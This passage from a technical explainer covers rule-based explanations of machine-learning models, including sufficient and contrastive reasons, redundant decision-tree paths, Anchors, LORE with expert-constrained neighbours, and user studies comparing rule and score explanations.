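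The paper gives the forest's test accuracy as 97.33%, while the RuleSense paper gives 99.33% for a vessel forest with the same number of trees and extracted rules. The difference has no obvious explanation, but it doesn't affect the comparison between rule counts and SHAP values.

### Counting rules and testing interactions

Co-occurrence counts show which features or conditions a forest often uses together. To tell whether a count is unusual, we need to compare it with the count expected by chance. If severity appears in 60% of rules and mobility in 50%, we would expect both in 30% of rules even if the forest combined them at random.

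A count above this level can still come from the way trees grow. The first feature in a tree appears in every rule from that tree, so it shares a rule with every other feature in the tree. A strong predictor that is often chosen first will therefore appear alongside many other features, whether or not it interacts with them.

A low count can also be misleading, especially after cleaning. Take the forest from the section on correlated features, in which half of the trees test only severity and the other half test mobility first. Together they have five rules:

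| Rule | Trees | After removing subsumed rules |
|---|---|---|
| IF severity high THEN 1 | First half | Stays |
| IF severity not high THEN 0 | First half | Stays |
| IF mobility not low THEN 0 | Second half | Stays |
| IF mobility low AND severity high THEN 1 | Second half | Goes |
| IF mobility low AND severity not high THEN 0 | Second half | Goes |

After cleaning, no remaining rule contains both features, but every combination of their values gets the same output as before, including 0.5 where the first and third rules disagree. The interaction contrast is therefore still 0.5.

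Testing a candidate on the complete forest is therefore better. For the COVID-19 model, we could calculate the interaction contrast of disease level and mobility in the predicted probability of level 4 for one province. Repeating this for many provinces and dates would show when the two features' combined effect on the forest's prediction is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

The candidates also need testing on new data if the goal is to learn about real-world relationships and not just the forest. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* for a model of falls and related injuries, using records from 245,614 patients. Instead of counting rules, they found candidate pairs from the SHAP values of a survival forest, which predicts the time until an event. They then added 221 pairs to a standard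 regression model that had previously included only the separate effect of each feature.

Adding the 221 pairs raised the C-index, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, from 0.805 to 0.811 on held-out patients. The survival forest itself scored 0.820, so the pairs closed about two-fifths of the gap. At least some of them seem to help predict risk, but Yan and colleagues tested them all together, so the result doesn't show which ones.

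## Explaining one prediction with a rule

If a prediction depends on a combination of conditions, a rule can explain it by stating that combination. For example, we can report "severity is high AND mobility is low, so the output is 1" instead of dividing credit between severity and mobility. Some methods derive the rule logically from the model, so it holds without exception. Others sample the model's outputs to find a rule that holds with high probability, or that approximates the model near the case being explained.

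### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of feature values that fixes the prediction, so dropping any value from the set makes a different prediction possible. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) treats this as the answer to "Why this prediction?" The answer to "Why not another one?" is a contrastive reason, a minimal set of features that we can change to get a different prediction while leaving the rest alone.

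The running example has the following reasons:

| Case | Output | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| High severity, low mobility | 1 | Severity and mobility together | Severity; mobility |
| High severity, mobility not low | 0 | Mobility | Mobility |
| Severity not high, low mobility | 0 | Severity | Severity |
| Severity not high, mobility not low | 0 | Severity; mobility | Severity and mobility together |

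In the first row, neither value alone is enough to give the output, and changing either one changes it. In the last row, each unmet condition is enough on its own to give 0, so we have to change both features to get a 1.

The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets of features that share at least one feature with every contrastive reason, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Izza and colleagues use this duality to calculate one list of reasons from the other.

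Sufficient reasons also distinguish between models that several attribution scores do not. When both conditions hold, severity and mobility are each a sufficient reason if the model uses OR, but together form a single sufficient reason if it uses AND.

When a feature has many values, a reason that states the exact value can be too narrow. Izza and colleagues discuss a published decision tree that predicts reoffending from prior offences, age and juvenile crimes. For a 25-year-old, a reason that uses the person's own values would include "age is 25". Izza and colleagues prefer to use the condition on the tree's path, "age is 25 or under", which applies to more people.

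### Redundant conditions in a tree's path

We can read off the path that a case follows through a decision tree, but some conditions on that path may be unnecessary to explain the prediction. Suppose a tree for the running example splits on severity first. A province with high severity and normal mobility follows the path "severity high, mobility not low" to output 0. The severity condition is redundant because the output is 0 for any province where mobility is not low. It is on the path only because the tree splits on severity before mobility.

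Izza and colleagues examined a decision tree that classifies positions in noughts and crosses. It came from a tool that searches for optimal sparse trees, which are meant to be easy to interpret. One path tests five squares, the centre and the four corners. They checked all eight settings of the centre and the two left corners and found that the prediction never changed as long as X held the two right corners. Three of the five conditions were therefore redundant.

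Better tree learning cannot remove the problem. For example, a model might output 1 if at least one of ten conditions on different features holds. Any tree for this model must test the conditions one after another, so a case that meets only the last one follows a path with ten conditions, nine of which are redundant. Reordering the tests doesn't help, since some condition has to come last. Izza and colleagues prove that even the smallest tree for a function can have paths arbitrarily longer than the sufficient reason, and that only a very restricted class of functions has trees with no redundancy. They also found redundant conditions in trees from textbooks and from several learning algorithms. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) had reported redundancy in trees from two learning tools, IAI and ITI.

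Removing the redundant conditions is easy:

1. Start with all the conditions on the path.
2. Drop one condition and check whether the remaining ones still rule out every path that leads to a different prediction.
3. If they do, leave the condition out. If not, put it back.
4. Repeat for each of the other conditions.

In the severity-first tree, the only path to output 1 requires high severity and low mobility. If we drop "severity high" from our path, "mobility not low" still rules out output 1. If we also drop "mobility not low", output 1 becomes possible, so we put that condition back. The explanation is "mobility not low".

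### The cost in trees, lists and ensembles

Each check in a tree takes one pass through its nodes, so the whole procedure takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. Izza and colleagues report that this time is negligible in practice. Listing all the contrastive reasons is also fast, because each one corresponds to a path with a different prediction, and a tree has only as many paths as leaves. Finding the smallest sufficient reason, however, is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

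For decision lists, even step 2 is hard. To find out whether another prediction is still possible, we look for an input that satisfies some rule with that prediction and fails every rule above it. An input fails a rule if at least one of the rule's conditions is false. Finding such an input is an instance of the satisfiability problem (SAT), which has no known fast general algorithm. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* therefore uses a SAT solver, a program specialised in such problems.

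Ensembles have a similar difficulty. An input reaches one leaf in every tree, and those leaves decide the vote. A forest of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has about 10¹⁵⁰ combinations of leaves. Many combinations are impossible because their conditions contradict each other, but we can't tell which without comparing conditions across trees. Finding an exact reason therefore takes little computation for a single tree but may take a great deal for a forest, and most rule ensembles come from forests.

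### What a sufficient reason leaves open

A rule doesn't show how high the predicted probability is. Suppose one classifier gives a province a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.99, and both exceed 0.5 only when severity is high and mobility is low. The sufficient reason is the same for both predictions, even though the first is barely above 0.5.

A prediction may also have several sufficient reasons. In a majority vote of three conditions that all hold, any two conditions form a sufficient reason. An explanation that shows only one pair makes the third condition look irrelevant. The number of reasons can grow very quickly. If a model needs at least five of ten conditions, a case that meets all ten has 252 minimal reasons. The procedure above returns just one, which depends on the order in which it drops conditions.

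Some reasons for a prediction are not on the path. In the noughts-and-crosses tree, one case follows a path whose only reason is that X holds the top-left and bottom-left squares. In this case, X also holds the bottom-right and top-right squares, which are also enough for the prediction. Izza and colleagues exclude such reasons from path explanations because they do little to explain why the cases on that path get their prediction. Both reasons are equally valid for explaining the behaviour of the model as a whole.

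Nor do two conditions in the same sufficient reason have to interact with each other. Suppose a model outputs s when a third feature t is 1, and m when t is 0:

f(s, m, t) = st + m(1 − t)

If severity (s) and mobility (m) are both 1, the output is 1 whatever t is, and neither is enough alone, so together they are a sufficient reason. But the contrast of s and m is 0 at both values of t, because the output depends only on s when t is 1 and only on m when t is 0. Each of them interacts with t, which isn't in the reason.

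With only two yes/no features, this cannot happen. If both values are needed to fix a predicted class, changing either one alone must change the output, so the contrast in predicted class is non-zero. The contrast in log-odds can still be zero. In the earlier model with log-odds of −4 + 3s + 3m, the pair is the sufficient reason for predicting class 1, but the two effects just add in log-odds. A sufficient reason is therefore a good way to find combinations worth testing with the contrast.

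### Anchors

Logical reasons require access to the model's internal structure and allow no exceptions. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) relaxes both requirements. An anchor is a rule that applies to the case and, as long as it holds, the model almost always makes the same prediction when the other features vary. Finding an anchor requires only running the model.

"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" opens with a sentiment classifier that rates "This movie is not bad" as positive. A LIME explanation of this prediction gives "not" a positive score, so a reader may expect the word to push other sentences toward a positive rating too, but it has the opposite effect in "This movie is not very good". The anchor for the prediction is the rule "not" AND "bad", which applies only to sentences that contain both words.

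Two numbers describe a candidate rule. Its precision is the share of sampled cases matching the rule that get the same prediction as the original case. Its coverage is the share of all sampled cases that match it. For a province with high severity and low mobility, the numbers are:

| Candidate rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.1 | 1 |
| Severity high | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mobility low | 0.2 | 0.5 |
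| Severity high AND mobility low | 1 | 0.1 |

Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95, so the only anchor is the joint rule. The precisions are the same four averages used in the Shapley calculation, which turns them into scores of 0.6 and 0.3. Anchors instead searches for a combination whose average is high enough and reports it.

For a province where neither condition holds, "severity not high" and "mobility not low" both have a precision of 1. Anchors selects the first because it covers 80% of cases instead of 50%. The rule with no conditions already has a precision of 0.9, since the model outputs 0 for 90% of cases. If we lowered the threshold to 0.9, an empty explanation would meet the definition, so we have to choose the threshold carefully when one class is much more common than the other.

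### The search and its guarantee

Testing every combination of conditions is infeasible, so Anchors builds rules step by step:

1. Begin with an empty rule and extend it with each condition that the case meets.
2. Estimate the precision of each candidate by drawing cases that match it and running the model on them.
3. Keep the ten candidates with the highest precision and extend each by one more condition.
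4. Record every rule that passes the precision test, and discard candidates whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor so far.
5. When no candidates remain, return the anchor with the highest coverage.

Step 2 could waste many model runs on poor candidates. To avoid this, Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower limit for each candidate's precision. It draws more samples for the current best candidate and its closest competitor, and stops when the competitor can't be better by more than a set tolerance, which they chose to be 0.1. Each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

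A rule passes the precision test only if the lower limit on its precision is above 0.95. This is meant to guarantee, with a probability of at least 95%, that the true precision is at least 0.95. If we drew a fixed number of samples and allowed no errors, we would need 59 samples, because a rule with a precision of 0.95 has about a 5% chance of getting 59 right in a row.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the anchor has the highest possible coverage or includes every condition in the model's rule. Suppose the rule has a third condition that holds in 97% of cases. The anchor "severity high AND mobility low" then has a precision of 0.97 and passes without the third condition, which a sufficient reason would include.

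Like the greedy tree learners described earlier, the search can also struggle with pure interactions. If a model computes a balanced XOR of two features out of 100, every single condition has a precision of 0.5, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing among them. If it keeps ten at random, there is a 19% chance that they include at least one of the two relevant features. Later rounds may still find the pair, but the anchor may then also contain useless conditions.

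The choice of intervals for numerical features is another source of error. The Alan Turing Institute warns that Anchors needs continuous features to be divided into intervals, which can create arbitrary thresholds. Chen, Cui and colleagues (2024) write in *Enabling Regional Explainability by Automatic and Model-agnostic Rule Extraction* that dividing each feature separately also implicitly assumes the features are independent. Their method chooses the intervals while searching for the region with the highest share of a chosen class, given a maximum number of conditions and a minimum number of training cases.

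### Precision on real and synthetic cases

Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a user who applied explanations to new cases from three tabular datasets, about income, rearrest and loans. The user was right 93–100% of the time when using anchors on the cases they applied to, compared with 66–81% when using LIME's scores on every case. However, an average anchor applied to only 1% to 29% of the test cases, depending on the data and the model. Several anchors chosen to complement each other can cover more cases. For boosted trees on the rearrest data, an average anchor covered 4.8% of the cases, while a set of ten chosen this way covered about half.

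Some anchors show where a model uses a combination of features. For the loan data, one anchor for a bad loan has a single condition, a credit score of at most 649. An anchor for a good loan combines a score between 649 and 699 with a loan of $5,400 to $10,000. The loan amount affects this model's prediction when the score is in that middle range, while a score below it is enough alone to predict a bad loan.

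Anchors become long when a case lies close to the boundary between classes. The model gave one man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor needed nine of his 12 features. Such a rule shows that the prediction is fragile, but it applies to hardly anyone else, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful here.

Like Shapley values, precision also depends on how we draw the sampled cases. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the features in the rule and draw the rest of the row from the whole dataset, which is independent removal. In the version of the running example where mobility is low in every high-severity province, this gives "severity high" a precision of 0.5, so the anchor still includes both conditions. With conditional removal, its precision is 1, and the mobility condition disappears from the explanation.

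Logical reasons involve the same choice. By default, a logical reason must hold for every conceivable input, including combinations of feature values that never occur. Izza and colleagues' method for trees can also take constraints into account. If we add the constraint "IF severity is high THEN mobility is low", high severity alone becomes a sufficient reason. This shorter explanation is valid for real provinces, but it no longer shows that the model requires low mobility.

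### LORE and constrained neighbours

LORE (Local Rule-based Explanation) adds rules about what would change the prediction. Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, describe how it works:

1. Copy the case many times, then alter and recombine the copies with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the variants that best meet a target. One target is to stay similar to the case with the same prediction, and the other is to stay similar with a different prediction.
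2. Run the model on these synthetic neighbours and fit a small decision tree to the results.
3. Report the path of the original case as the factual rule.
4. Report paths that lead to other predictions with few changes as counterfactual rules.

For a province with high severity and low mobility, a tree that splits on severity first gives the factual rule "severity high AND mobility low, so 1". The counterfactual rules are "severity not high, so 0" and "severity high AND mobility not low, so 0". Together they show that both conditions are necessary for a prediction of 1, which a list of scores can't show.

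The factual rule is a path through the small tree, so it can contain redundant conditions, and it describes the original model only where the tree and the model agree. Unlike Anchors, this procedure does not test the rule's precision before reporting it.

Altering features separately can produce unrealistic neighbours, such as a province that jumps from the lowest disease level to the highest in a week, or a vessel whose minimum speed is above its median speed. Cappuccio and colleagues therefore built generators that respect expert knowledge. They tested them on random forests for the two problems that RuleSense also covers, COVID-19 levels in Spanish provinces and the movements of fishing vessels.

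For COVID-19, the generator changes disease and mobility levels from week to week using probabilities estimated from the real data, so gradual changes are more common than abrupt ones. For vessels, it keeps the four speed measures in the correct order and more often changes the features that a decision tree uses to separate the predicted activity from the rest. The researchers also asked language models (GPT-4o for COVID-19 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for vessels) to write generators from a description of the data and its constraints.

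The table shows the results for vessels. The distances are averages over repeated runs, and the tree sizes are for one example case. The third column gives the energy distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

| Source of neighbours | Distance from the case | Energy distance from training data | Leaves in the tree | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 119.1 | 111.9 | 153 | 9 |
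| Nearest real cases | 9.7 | 5.1 | 59 | 9 |
| LORE's genetic algorithm | 6.0 | 12.9 | 39 | 9 |
| Expert constraints | 2.2 | 13.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Constraints and genetic algorithm | 1.3 | 15.0 | 6 | 4 |
| Generator written by Gemini | 11.9 | 8.1 | 5 | 3 |

Expert constraints kept the neighbours much closer to the case and made the trees far smaller. The energy distances only weakly support Cappuccio and colleagues' conclusion that the neighbours were also more realistic. The constrained neighbours were no more similar to the training data than those from LORE's own algorithm. For COVID-19, neighbours made by random changes had a lower energy distance (0.38) than those from the constrained generator (1.75), even though random changes don't take into account how an epidemic develops. The measure compares neighbours of one case with the whole dataset, so a generator scores worse for staying close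 to the case. Counting how many neighbours break a known constraint would be more informative.

The researchers expected better neighbours to produce better explanations, but report that they did not. One of the COVID-19 rules predicts level 3 if the level two weeks earlier was not 3 and the level six weeks earlier was not 4. The rule leaves three possible levels for each week and describes no trend, which was also the epidemiologist's complaint about the rules in RuleSense. Cappuccio and colleagues blame LORE's search for the fewest conditions that separate the classes, which ignores how the features relate to each other.

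The small trees also limit the length of the rules. A tree with three leaves has at most two conditions on a path, so it cannot express a rule with three. The tree sizes reported for COVID-19 are uncertain, because the paper lists a tree with a single split for the constrained generator but prints a rule with eight conditions for it.

### How well people predict a model from rules

A correct rule is useful only if people can apply it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by asking 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course to predict models' outputs for new cases. The students could answer "I don't know". Two models used tabular data to predict income and rearrest, and the other task was answering questions about two images. Each student saw LIME explanations for one table and one image, and anchors for the other table and image.

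The study reports how often students answered and how often those answers were correct. Multiplying the two gives the approximate share of all questions that students got right or wrong after seeing one explanation:

| Task | LIME: right | LIME: wrong | LIME: no answer | Anchors: right | Anchors: wrong | Anchors: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61% | 28% | 11% | 43% | 0% | 57% |
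| Rearrest | 54% | 1% | 45% | 24% | 1% | 75% |
| First image | 41% | 30% | 29% | 30% | 2% | 68% |
| Second image | 41% | 13% | 46% | 27% | 0% | 73% |

Students with anchors made very few mistakes, mainly because they knew when the explanation didn't apply. But they got fewer questions right in every task. Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise accuracy on the questions students answered, which was much higher with anchors in three of the four tasks and equal in the other. Which result matters more depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A doctor deciding whether to trust a model, for example, may do much better to say "I don't know" than to make a confident mistake.

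After a second explanation, anchors no longer led for income. Students were right on 87% of the income questions they attempted with anchors and 90% with LIME. For rearrest, the two methods had been equal after one explanation, but after the second, students were right 96% of the time with anchors and 73% with LIME. Anchors were also faster to use. After one explanation, students took 13 seconds per income prediction with anchors and 29 with LIME. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

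These results don't show that combining conditions helped. Anchors differ from LIME both in combining conditions and in stating exactly when they apply, and the study didn't test these differences separately. Students also weren't asked what would happen if one condition in a joint rule failed. An anchor alone doesn't determine this, because its guarantee covers only cases where all its conditions hold.

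### When people prefer scores to rules

People can also find rules harder to read than scores. Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, studied a model with 301 rules that predicts the risk of arm lymphoedema, a swelling that can follow radiotherapy for breast cancer. They recruited 30 people, including both AI experts and others, and showed them predictions for four realistic patient profiles in three formats:

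- the predicted risk with the rules that applied to the patient
- a radar chart of the contributing factors
- a list of factors with percentage weights.

Participants rated each format from 1 to 5 for interpretability and usefulness. The raw rules scored significantly lower than the chart and the list on both measures, and the chart and the list did not differ significantly from each other. The format accounted for about 38% of the variation in the interpretability ratings. AI experts and other participants gave similar ratings.

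The preferred formats omit the combinations of features in the rules. Umbrico and colleagues calculate a factor's weight from how often it appears in the rules that apply to the patient. If the only such rule were "severity high AND mobility low", their formula would give severity and mobility a score of 0.5 each. The chart would show two equal factors, but not that the rule required both. Two separate rules with equal coverage, one for each feature, would produce the same chart except for the size of the scores.

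Ribeiro and colleagues gave people one short rule at a time and measured their predictions, while Umbrico and colleagues showed people the unprocessed output of a large model and measured their opinions, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Participants in the Umbrico study may have disliked the number and format of the rules rather than the idea of a joint condition. Their high rating for a chart also doesn't show that they understood the prediction better, since someone can find a chart clear and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

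People can misread even a short rule because the word "and" is ambiguous. In "discounts for students and pensioners", it means that either group qualifies. Someone who reads "provinces with high severity and low mobility" the same way would mistake the running example for an OR rule. "Only if both conditions hold" is a safer wording, provided someone has checked that it is true of the model. For the running example, the contrastive reasons provide that check, because each condition appears among them on its own.
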